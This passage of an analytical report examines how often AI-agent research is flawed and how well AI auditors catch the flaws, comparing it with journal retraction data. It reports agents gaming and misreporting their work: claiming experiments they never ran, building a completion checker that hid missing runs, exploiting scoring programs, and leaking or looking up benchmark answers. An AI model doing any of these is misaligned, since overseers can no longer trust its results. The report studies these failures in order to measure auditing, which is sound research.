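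Direct audits give a better idea of how much journals miss. Richardson and colleagues cite a check of more than 20,000 articles from 1995 to 2014 that found inappropriately duplicated images in 3.8% of them. At least half of those cases suggested deliberate manipulation. If only half deserved retraction, and every retraction were for a duplicated image, a retraction rate of 0.04% would mean that journals had retracted about 2% of the articles that deserved it. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes an audit with a broader standard, in which 95 of 374 trials used in medical reviews (25%) failed a screen for trustworthiness. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that Richardson's team estimates the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number identified.

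### Tools and raw data

Better detection tools can raise or lower the number of retractions. In *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025), Zhou, Lou and colleagues attribute part of the worldwide rise to software that finds plagiarism, duplicated images and paper-mill products. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), the publisher MDPI reports that image or data manipulation accounted for 15% of retractions in 2025, and that such cases appear to be decreasing as journals build detection tools into their processes. Both accounts can be right, because running a tool on published papers adds retractions, while running it on submissions stops flawed papers before publication. An AI project could similarly lower its reported correction rate by having its auditor check drafts instead of finished results.

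Access to raw data can matter even more. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he obtained a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements, and in 6 (2%) of the 373 trials without one. A manuscript typically reports averages for a handful of characteristics, but a spreadsheet has thousands of cells, in which an auditor can see copied blocks of patients or repeating sequences of numbers.

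Selection could bias the comparison, because at first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. In March 2019 the journal began requesting them routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. The share of submissions in which Carlisle found false data then rose from 4% to 29%. After allowing for access to spreadsheets, Carlisle found no separate effect of the date, so there is no sign that authors had become less honest. Selection also seems to explain little of the high rate among trials with spreadsheets, since Carlisle found false data in 8 of 16 (50%) before the change and 59 of 137 (43%) after it. However, the routine requests still targeted particular countries, so 43% is not an estimate for medicine as a whole, and Carlisle alone made all the judgments.

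Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the trials from the later period. The journal had judged that 35 of them would have deserved retraction if published, and it had patient-level data for all 35. Bramley and colleagues could not reliably identify these trials by other features, such as size, funding or advance registration. An auditing agent that reads only the finished paper is like an editor without patient-level data, so projects that give their auditors code and execution traces may report much higher correction rates for the same quality of work.

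### Delay, batches and policy

Oppenlaender used the Retraction Watch database, a public catalog of retractions, to compare ten publishers, six of which are shown in the table. The rates cover publications from 1997 to early 2026.

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median days to retraction | A feature of its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 3.97 | 558 | Largest output of the ten |
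| SAGE | 5.46 | 818 | Many warnings short of retraction |
| ACM (computing society) | 5.65 | 189 | One incident supplies 98% |
| IEEE (engineering society) | 17.70 | 41 | Almost all conference papers |
| PLoS | 26.82 | 1,568 | Wide mix of reasons |
| Hindawi | 320.02 | 480 | Mass retractions in 2022–2023 |

Hindawi's rate, the highest, is about 80 times Elsevier's, the lowest. This does not show that Hindawi's papers were 80 times as likely to be flawed, and several parts of the difference have known causes.

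Delays in retraction distort any comparison of recent years. Half of PLoS's retractions took more than four years, so its record for 2024 papers will look clean for some time, whereas IEEE's is probably almost complete. Zhou and colleagues found that the worldwide retraction rate peaked at about 41 per 10,000 for papers from 2022 and then fell in every discipline. They attribute the fall to lag, because many of the later papers that deserve retraction have not yet been retracted. A fairer comparison counts only retractions within a fixed time after publication, such as three years, and leaves out papers younger than that. For the same reason, OpenAI's count of three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts after one day should be compared only with other projects' first-day counts.

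Batch retractions can dominate a publisher's record. Hindawi published 0.8% of the papers in Oppenlaender's data but accounts for 25% of the retractions. Most of those came after the publisher Wiley bought Hindawi and investigations uncovered paper-mill activity in its journals. At ACM, 347 of 354 retractions came from two conference proceedings that the society retracted together in 2021. Without them, ACM's retraction rate would be about 0.1 per 10,000 papers instead of 5.65. The 81 optimization bounds that failed because of one faulty checker are the same kind of event in an AI project, and a year's rate could depend on whether such an event occurred that year.

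A few prolific people can have a similar effect over a longer period. Steen and colleagues found that the research groups of Joachim Boldt and Naoki Mori were responsible for 97 of the 374 articles that journals retracted in 2011, or 26%. A few editors can also account for many retractions. Richardson and colleagues flagged 45 editors at PLOS ONE, 0.25% of the total, because unusually many of the papers they accepted later drew retractions or criticism, or because other flagged editors had handled their own submissions unusually often. These 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it retracted. In an AI project, a single model, prompt or lenient auditor could be the source of most downgrades, and the overall rate would then be weak evidence about the rest of the system.

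A publisher's policy determines which flaws lead to retraction. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high." The database contains no ACM retractions for plagiarism or misconduct, and none from before 2020, although ACM's digital library goes back to 1997. ACM also keeps an archive of removed works that is closed to outsiders. Its low retraction rate outside the 2021 incident may therefore reflect sound papers, a high threshold, or removals that outsiders can't count. Fanelli advised being suspicious of journals that retract very rarely or never, and that seems right here.

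SAGE often publishes expressions of concern, which warn readers about a paper before a final decision. Adding them to its retractions would raise its total by 38%, while ACM's total would rise by only one. Similarly, if two AI projects count only withdrawals, the count will leave out more of the self-correction by a project that marks doubtful claims as unsupported than by one that waits until it can withdraw them.

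Publicly reported flaws may not lead to a correction or retraction. Richardson and colleagues assembled 2,213 articles that users of PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, had linked to other articles through duplicated images. Journals had retracted 34% of them. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 papers with reports on PubPeer, of which journals had corrected 21.5%. Some of those reports may have been wrong or minor. If an auditing agent's objections lead to changes this rarely, the project's self-correction rate will be far below the rate at which the agent finds flaws.

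### Notices and databases

Researchers who want to separate fraud from honest error have to rely on retraction notices, many of which are vague. Of IEEE's 10,094 retractions in Oppenlaender's dataset, 9,526 have notices with limited or no information about the cause. Fanelli cites a finding that nearly 60% of notices for retractions linked to misconduct mention only error, lost data or failed replication. A count of retractions "for error" will therefore include many cases of fraud. A project's change log has the same problem if it records that a result changed but not whether the agents fixed a typo or abandoned a theorem.

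The choice of database also changes the rate. Venturini and colleagues used OpenAlex, which covers a very wide range of publications, and their totals give a retraction rate of 0.03%. Zhou and colleagues used the narrower Web of Science and found a rate of 0.11%. Zhou's data run to 2024 and include 2022, the record year for retracted papers, but excluding that year would only lower the rate to about 0.09%. Most of the gap seems to come from what each group counted as a publication and which retractions it could match.

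Retraction counts for a single researcher vary just as much. Yoshitaka Fujii, an anesthesiologist who fabricated data, has 98 retractions at Oppenlaender's ten publishers, but *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* puts the total at 172. Some removals appear in no database. *Predicting retracted research* describes "stealth retractions", in which a journal deletes a paper, often without a notice. A comparison of AI projects could be misleading for the same reason if one project counts every abandoned draft as an audited result and another counts only what it released.

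Fanelli's argument also relied on database coverage. PubMed began recording errata only in 1987, so a researcher who used it could easily have concluded that errata were recent and increasing. Web of Science has errata going back to at least 1901, and that long, flat record made the errata test possible.

### Springer Nature's retractions fall by half

Springer Nature reported on its *Research Integrity* web page that it made 2,923 retractions in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025, a fall of 50%, although it published more articles in 2025 (539,000, up from 482,000). Papers published before January 2023 made up 61.5% of the 2024 retractions, and papers published before January 2024 made up 57% of the 2025 retractions. The publisher describes retracting these older papers as part of its commitment to "cleaning up the academic record."

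In the breakdown, retractions of older papers fell from 1,797 to 833, and retractions of papers from the current or previous year fell from 1,126 to 628. A shrinking backlog of old cases therefore cannot fully explain the decline, unless the retractions of recent papers also included large batches in 2024 that had no equivalent in 2025. Effort does not seem to have fallen. Research Information's *Springer Nature reports growth in submissions, usage and OA publishing* says that the company increased its research integrity staff to 75 during 2025 and added AI tools to its manuscript screening. More screening could have reduced the number of flawed papers published. But investigations are slow, and a larger staff may also have opened cases that will end in retractions in 2026 or later.

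In *Scientific Reports 2025*, David (2026), an outside critic, reviewed papers that Springer Nature's largest journal published in the year after it announced a crackdown on fraud, and was not convinced that the plan had worked. David chose particular papers to highlight, so the review cannot measure how common the problems were, but it does mean that the lower count does not prove the journal is cleaner.

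In *Putting Integrity at the Heart of Springer Nature*, the company writes that the 2,923 retractions represent 0.6% of the content it published in 2024, while noting that they cover papers from several years. The same calculation for 2025 gives 0.27%. Neither figure is the share of any group of papers that the publisher retracted, because the numerator and denominator don't cover the same papers. Springer Nature published about 1,021,000 articles in 2024 and 2025 together and had retracted 628 of them, or 0.06%, by the end of 2025. That share will grow as investigations finish, and a count of the cases still open at the end of each year would help readers estimate by how much.

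## How often AI-produced research is flawed, and how many flaws AI auditors catch

Estimates of the flawed share, p, are largely guesswork when they rely on retraction counts. The evidence is better for research by AI agents, because several teams have audited every paper in a batch. The share they found flawed ranged from 7% to 100%, depending mostly on which agents wrote the papers and what the auditors counted as a flaw.

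### 135 follow-up papers by nine agents

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification. It had no time limit and had to submit a paper, code and execution logs.

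GPT-6 Astra graded the submissions against two lists of conditions, which the agents had seen in advance. The integrity list covers whether the work is believable, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs. The other list covers what the scientist wanted the follow-up to achieve. No submission met every condition, and 114 of the 135 (84%) failed at least one integrity item. The method did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them.

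The strictness of the pass rule explains little of the 84% failure rate. A paper failed if it missed a single item, which can make good work look bad. If the list had 30 items and an agent satisfied each one 98% of the time, independently, only 55% of its papers would pass. But when Lee and colleagues passed every paper that satisfied at least 90% of its integrity items, 104 papers (77%) still failed. Six of the nine agents had no passing papers under either rule, and on average these agents satisfied only 54% to 67% of the items.

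The other three agents did much better. GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 11. An overseer whose project uses GPT-6 Astra might therefore expect the share of flawed papers to be closer to 27% than 84%, although with only 15 papers the 95% interval runs from 11% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own papers, so 27% is too low if it overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes. Lee and colleagues found that its grades matched all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its goal. However, the scientists read no papers by GPT-6 Astra and were not asked about integrity.

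These papers had already been through a kind of self-audit. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the submission complete. So the 84% is closer to the share of papers still flawed after self-review than to the share of first drafts that were flawed. The self-reviews were lenient, and in 58 of the 64 submissions whose logs the researchers read, the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite contrary evidence.

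In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs never started. The agent kept trusting the checker in its later reviews.

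### Google's audit of 75 papers

Researchers at Google Cloud used a narrower definition of a flaw. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, compared their own research system, also called ScientistOne, with four others. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as scheduling database transactions, and all five used the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit consisted of four checks:

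- rerunning the code to see whether it achieves the score given in the paper;
- looking for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scoring program;
- looking up every reference to see whether it exists;
- comparing the method described in the paper with the method in the code.

The score failed to reproduce in 18 of the 60 papers where this check was possible (30%). The code broke the rules in 11 of 75 papers (15%), and 36 papers (48%) described a method fundamentally different from the one in the code. Of 1,115 references, 66 (6%) were to works that do not exist. Meng and colleagues do not report how many papers had at least one of these faults, but their counts imply a share between 48% and 81%. It would be 48% if the papers that failed the other checks were all among the 36, and it cannot exceed 81% because 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers passed every check.

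These failures vary in seriousness. Five programs by the AutoResearchClaw system crashed when rerun alone because helper files were missing. Sakana's AI Scientist v2 committed ten of the 11 rule violations, and the researchers attribute most of them to the system's poor fit with the benchmark. But in four Sakana papers, the reported score came from a different experiment than the submitted code. One of these papers reported a score of 25.39 for code that scores 22.79, an error that would deserve a correction in any journal.

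Of ScientistOne's own papers, 7% (one in 15) were flawed. The system had an advantage because its designers had built in a verifier that compares each claim with its evidence before the paper is finished, which covers much of what the audit later checked. The 7% is good evidence that a system can prevent these particular faults, but little evidence about faults that neither the verifier nor the audit checks for. For example, the audit checks whether a cited paper exists, but the integrity audit described in *FARS* (2026), a report on a system that generated 166 papers, also counts real papers cited for claims they do not contain.

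Human reviewers confirmed every fault flagged by the first three checks, so false alarms from those checks should be rare. Missed faults are harder to rule out. One paper's code rearranged the columns of a table within each row to inflate its score. The audit had counted the same trick as a violation in another system's paper, but this time only two of the five AI judges flagged it, so the paper passed.

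### A thousand economics papers, and some by people

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), a project that generated 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. The two economists later scanned all of the papers with an AI verifier. According to a report in The Economist, quoted in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026), the scan found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, in some cases one that invalidated the headline result.

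For comparison, The Economist and a verification firm, Refine, examined 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models reviewed each paper, and a person looked it over for serious errors. This process turned up 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error. The Economist warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. The verifiers differed, and "severe" in one may not mean the same as "grave" in the other.

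By a looser standard, human economists look nearly as unreliable as the agents. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model rerun the published code and data behind 4,452 journal articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices (78%). Not every discrepancy is the economists' fault. Cowen also quotes an account of a study in which AI reproduced 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method, and mistakes by the AI and by the original researchers were about equally responsible for the discrepancies.

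| Papers audited | What counts as a flaw | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by APE agents | Any error | 100% |
| 1,000 by APE agents | A severe error | 84% |
| 135 in *Into the Unknown* | Any failed integrity item | 84% |
| 135 in *Into the Unknown* | More than 10% of integrity items failed | 77% |
| 15 by GPT-6 Astra in *Into the Unknown* | Any failed integrity item | 27% |
| 75 in Google's audit | Method differs from code | 48% |
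| 15 by ScientistOne in Google's audit | Any of four faults | 7% |
| 4,452 published economics articles | Any discrepancy when rerun | 78% |
| 100 in top economics journals | A grave error | About 10% |

The kind of research matters too. Google's systems worked on problems with a fixed scoring program, which leaves less to misreport than an open-ended follow-up in plasma physics. An overseer should therefore take p from an audit that covered similar tasks and models and used the same threshold for a downgrade. Using the 84% for a project that has newer models and downgrades only serious errors could make p several times too high.

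All these shares count what an auditor flagged, so each is a D, affected by both false alarms and misses. For the two figures of 84%, even if the auditor caught every flawed paper, the true flawed share could be below half only if it also wrongly flagged more than 68% of the sound ones. That false alarm rate is conceivable when one mistaken objection is enough to fail a paper. But most papers in *Into the Unknown* failed many items, so the flawed share there was probably well above half.

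### CRED and the rise from 30% to 99%

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed to know how many errors a verifier would miss before they could trust a scan of 1,000 papers. They began by writing a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists types of error that matter in policy evaluation. In their hypothetical example, a paper claims to use panel data downloaded from the US Census Bureau, apply a particular regression method, and find an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a verifier should be able to check it. The codebook is at version 0.92, and they expect to keep revising it, much as the International Classification of Diseases has gone through ten revisions.

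The CRED benchmark measures a verifier's catch rate, S, which is the share of known errors of these types that it detects. The main test uses papers with a single error, and by September 2026 the two economists had run it on 80 configurations of models and settings. They also tested 18 of these configurations on papers with two errors, to see whether one error interferes with finding the other, and ran 10 of them repeatedly, to see whether a verifier finds the same errors again.

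In February 2026 the best models caught about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. An increase from 30% to 99% could by itself more than triple a project's self-correction rate.

The lowest price at which a verifier could catch half of the errors also fell about 90-fold over the past year. Groups of verifiers built largely from open-weight models, which anyone can download, were especially good value. Projects can no longer easily cite cost as a reason to audit only a sample of their results.

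The 99% figure is for papers with one error each, and recall falls when a paper contains several. Agents' papers often do, judging by *Into the Unknown*. The drop matters less if the auditor only has to decide whether to downgrade a paper, because catching one serious flaw is enough. If a paper has two flaws and the auditor has an independent 80% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one in 96% of such papers. But if the producer repairs only the flaws the auditor caught and the paper counts as corrected, a third of the papers the auditor objected to in this example would still contain a flaw.

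*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested AI auditors on records of agents' actions that contained two defects. Depending on the model, the auditors reported exactly one of the defects in 62% to 100% of tasks, and both in at most 33%. The prompts may explain part of the shortfall, because they told the auditors that only one record or step was faulty, which gave them a good reason to stop after finding one defect.

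An auditor can also achieve high recall by objecting to everything, so recall has to be read alongside precision, the share of objections that are correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether a verifier's findings were valid, but that verifier was Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, and the 99% recall figure is for its successor. Combining the older model's precision with the newer model's recall is justified only if there is some reason to think the newer model doesn't object more readily.

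Verifiers also give confidence scores, but the two economists found these too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. If the scores were well calibrated, findings given 90% confidence would be right nine times out of ten, and an overseer could send people only the doubtful cases. An overseer who relied on the actual scores would probably skip some of the papers that most needed human review, so it is safer to choose at least part of the sample for review at random.

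### Paper, code and logs

How many flaws an auditor catches depends heavily on what it can see. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To make sure the systems had not seen the task in training, they invented one in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes. They looked for four failures: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and selecting which results to report after seeing the test scores.

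Researchers tested two AI research systems for leakage by flipping the labels of 20% or 30% of the examples. If a fifth of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%, so a higher score would suggest that the system had peeked at the test data. The test found no sign that either system had. But both sometimes created their own datasets or used only part of the ones provided, and didn't disclose this in the paper. Both also chose which experiments to report using a mechanism that had access to the test scores and favored experiments that did well on them, even when their training or validation results were weak.

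Selecting the best of many results leaves little trace in a paper. If a system tries twenty variants and writes up the one with the best test score, the method, its code and the reported number can all agree, and the other nineteen variants appear only in the logs. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether projects had one of these flaws. Its accuracy was 51% from the final paper alone, where chance would be 50%, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. The logs helped most in detecting problems with benchmark choice, metrics and selective reporting, while the code helped most in detecting faulty implementations.

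For these kinds of flaw, an auditor that sees only finished papers may therefore produce mostly noise, and its project's self-correction rate might not mean much, whether high or low.

*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar pattern. An AI reviewer with a single general prompt caught 11 of 27 defects the researchers had inserted. It caught five of six mistakes in naming reporting guidelines, which appear in the text, but only one of five defects in the generated code. Ordinary programs with fixed rules caught all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean material. The perfect score is unsurprising because the programs had been written for those classes of defect, but the result suggests that projects shouldn't rely on a language model for checks a simple program can do.

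*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, analysis and version of its code, so that anyone can return to the exact state that produced a finding. Separate audit agents have access to all of these records. In one test, the researchers altered claims from the system's work and asked an auditor to find the errors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%, which means it caught at least 93% of the errors.

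This looks far better than the 74% that Luo and colleagues' auditor achieved, but altered claims are easier to find than selective reporting. An altered claim contradicts the saved record, so an auditor can find it by looking up the right entry. To find selective reporting, an auditor has to notice a pattern across many individually accurate entries.

Queen and colleagues also ran a trial with human reviewers. Those who could use an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. The proportion of reported findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high with the agent as with only the paper and the code. The direction of the effect is believable, since few people can read tens of thousands of lines of code in a sitting. The exact ratios are less reliable, because if the reviewers without an agent found only a handful of errors, one more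 would have lowered the 14 considerably.

The audit agents caught at least one flaw that nobody had planted. They found that DiscoveryAgent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The researchers traced this to a particular round, restored an earlier checkpoint, closed the gap in the sandbox and reran the affected work. An overseer who had only the final paper would probably have seen an unusually good result and no sign of a problem.

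### Execution and interpretation

Most of the flaws so far are in execution, where the agent did not do what the paper describes or did it wrongly. Auditors can often settle these by comparing two records. Flaws of interpretation, such as an unfair comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, require judgment about what the results mean.

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra flagged 21 submissions for misleading comparisons or conclusions and 90 for mismatches between paper and code. Misleading comparisons and conclusions may have been less common, or the auditor may have been worse at detecting them. The comparison with the scientists makes the second explanation plausible. The grading system agreed with all of their judgments on whether a paper had met its stated goal, and with 83% of their criticisms on the major weaknesses that its conditions covered. On scientific quality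 and impact, agreement fell to 64%, and a quarter of the criticisms were about things that the conditions did not cover.

One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without showing how that work motivated the new method. The AI judge had given the same paper high marks for engaging with the literature because the paper compared its method with several others, but those comparisons did not explain why the method took the form it did.

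Similarly, 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers passed every integrity check, but an automated reviewer would have accepted only six. The reviewer was a language model, so its verdicts are weaker evidence than the scientists' opinions. Meng and colleagues attribute some rejections to exaggerated wording such as "near-optimal", which their verifier often misses because there is no number to check.

Economic theory seems to pose the same difficulty. The Economist article that Cowen quotes describes an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda, who concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace human judgment about where to look. This may soon change, since recall on CRED has improved quickly. For now, a self-correction rate probably reflects mostly flaws of execution, so a low rate is weak evidence that a project's conclusions follow from its results.

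### From planted errors to natural ones

Most high catch rates were measured on errors that researchers planted so that they would know exactly what the auditor should find. An overseer needs the catch rate for natural errors, which the producing agent made by itself, and there are several reasons to expect that rate to be lower.

A planted error often contradicts the rest of the paper. If someone changes one number in a table, the text, the code and the other tables still reflect the old value. But when an agent makes a mistake early in a project, the later steps build on it. Meng and colleagues point out that the resulting paper can look coherent because the same error runs through every section. An auditor good at spotting contradictions would do well on planted errors but might miss mistakes an agent makes itself.

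Auditors also do better when told what to look for. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tested this on backtests, which measure how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. The main auditor examined 48 flawed backtests described in prose and 48 written as code. With an open prompt, it caught 39 of those in prose and 35 of those in code. When the prompt listed the eight types of flaw, it caught all 96.

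The gain was largest for a subtle flaw, in which the strategy's designer prepares the data using the whole period, so that information from the future leaks into the past. The auditor caught this flaw in only 1 of 12 cases without the list and in all 12 with it, so it could evidently recognize the flaw but had not checked for it. CRED's 99% likewise applies only to the kinds of error its codebook lists, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott do not claim that the list is complete. Agents that work in a new field or with new tools will sometimes make mistakes that nobody has listed.

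*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one AI checker on planted and natural mistakes in published papers about AI. The checker caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 possible natural mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%), an average of 4.4 confirmed mistakes per paper. The true number is about 7.3 per paper if the checker catches natural mistakes as often as planted ones, and about 15 if it catches them half as often. An overseer can't tell which estimate is closer from the confirmed mistakes alone, because they include only mistakes the checker caught.

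Another approach is to test auditors on natural errors that people have already found. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* did this in 2025 with 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to have led to an erratum or a retraction. No model scored above about 21%. The best models at the time caught around 30% of the planted errors in CRED, so natural errors may have been only modestly harder to catch, but the papers came from different fields and the tests were scored differently. The collection is also biased toward difficult cases, since peer reviewers had presumably missed most of these errors. Models have improved greatly since then, and a rerun with current ones would be more useful than either figure.

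Natural errors can also make an auditor look worse than it is. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document and counted every other finding as a false positive, even if it identified a real defect that was already there, as the researchers acknowledge. In papers like APE's, where the scan found errors in every paper, this scoring would penalize the most thorough auditors. Some natural errors may also be easy to catch. For example, anyone could have compared the logs with the plan and found that Claude Fable 5 never ran four of the experiments.

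The assumed catch rate strongly affects what an overseer should conclude. Suppose a project downgrades 12% of its results and never downgrades a sound one. If its auditor catches 99% of natural flaws, as the best verifier does with CRED's single errors, about 0.1% of the results that pass are still flawed. If it catches 60%, 9% of the results that pass are flawed. If it catches 21%, as the 2025 models did, more than half are.

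## When auditors downgrade sound results

If an auditor objects to everything, its project will report a very high self-correction rate. An overseer might mistake this for vigilance, even though the auditor has thrown out sound results along with flawed ones. The false-downgrade rate, F, would expose such an auditor, but measuring it requires results known to be sound. Some of the best recent evidence comes from an experiment in which AI agents ran their own scientific community, including a journal.

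### A journal run by agents

Ahmad and colleagues described the experiment in *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint that Maier (2026) summarizes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The experiment began in one laboratory, then grew to five and later 35. People chose the topics and set up the hardware and budgets, but had to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, each study came with runnable code, raw data and a record linking every number in the paper to the experiment that produced it, so other agents could test an objection by running code.

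In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents (32%) publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. The 32% is a share of agents, so it can't be compared with a rate per result. It also doesn't show how many of the 32 original claims were wrong, because an agent that gave up a sound claim would count the same as one that gave up a false claim.

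At least one withdrawal was clearly justified. In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. When its referees ran out of credit and stopped work, the agent serving as editor read the code of three waiting submissions itself. Within 15 minutes it found a serious gap between the code and the claims in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

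### Sixteen drafts, before and after correction

The journal's ordinary referees read only text. Maier reports that they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If the corrected versions count as sound, S is 69% and F is 63%, a gap of 6 percentage points. Sixteen drafts are too few to measure the gap precisely, and its approximate 95% interval runs from −25 to +36 points. F could also be higher, because the referees may have raised different objections to the other six corrected versions, which this count would leave out.

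With these error rates, a project's self-correction rate would barely depend on how many of its studies were flawed. If the project downgraded every study that drew an objection, D would be about 64% if a fifth of the studies were flawed and about 68% if four-fifths were. In the first case, the audit would downgrade five of every eight sound studies, and 17% of the studies that passed would still be flawed, compared with 20% before the audit.

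It is debatable whether the 10 repeated objections were false alarms. The corrected drafts disclosed their limitations, and in the agent editor's words, text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one." But a disclosed weakness can still be a reason to reject a paper. For example, a paper might claim that a program solves 90% of a set of problems, without disclosing that the program's prompt contains the answers. If the paper is revised to say so, its claim becomes true but of little interest. A journal editor could reasonably reject the revised paper even though it has nothing left to correct.

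A self-correction rate should depend on whether the claim as now written would mislead a reader. An objection to the revised paper is then a false alarm if the disclosure is as prominent as the claim, but it is fair if the abstract still reports 90% and only an appendix mentions the answers. If an overseer decides that all 10 objections were fair, that does not show that F is zero, because the corrected drafts were then not sound results and cannot be used to measure F. Either way, these referees objected about as often when authors had disclosed a weakness as when they had hidden one.

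### Running the objections as code

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the authors had deposited. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. If the journal had downgraded a headline claim after every criticism, this test would not have supported 175 of the 276 downgrades. Not all of those 175 criticisms were mistaken, because a criticism can be right about a secondary claim or identify a real fault that doesn't change the conclusion.

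Criticisms that referees labeled major succeeded more than twice as often as those they labeled minor. But a journal that followed up only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that overturned a conclusion.

The 49% is the precision of the major criticisms, and it depends on how many studies had a faulty conclusion. If half of them did, referees who picked studies at random would be right about half the time. Faulty conclusions seem to have been common. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a statistically nonsignificant result as proof that no effect existed.

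Maier also reports that when agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is compatible with the 101 overturned conclusions, because recomputing a finding checks only whether the number in the paper follows from the data. The number can be correct even if the experiment had leaked answers or the authors drew too strong a conclusion from it.

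Text-only judgments can also be too favorable. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That comparison used ratings by two Gemini models that read only text, and all 21 hosted text-only judges in the same study failed a sanity check on text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results.

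### "Not verified" and "false"

An auditor may also downgrade a claim because it could not confirm it. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often such claims are sound. They wrote a program that traces the numbers in the agents' papers from *Into the Unknown* to the agents' own result files.

The program looks for entries in the files that match the number, then scores how many words each entry's label shares with the sentence or table cell where the number appears. It repeats the search for ten decoys, slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if it reaches a minimum score and beats every decoy. For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 in a file, labeled as entropy in bits, and certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was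 a configuration setting. The program did not certify the number, and a human annotator agreed that the setting was not the result the sentence described.

The annotators labeled 211 numbers reported as results, without seeing the program's verdicts. They found that 78 of the 85 certified numbers (92%) came from the right source, so certification is strong evidence that a number is traceable. But they could also trace 80 of the 126 numbers the program had not certified.

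An auditor that downgraded every uncertified number would have caught 46 of the 53 unsupported ones, giving an S of 87%. It would also have downgraded 80 of the 158 supported ones, giving an F of 51%. For the papers as a whole, F would be higher, around 65%, because the researchers oversampled certified numbers.

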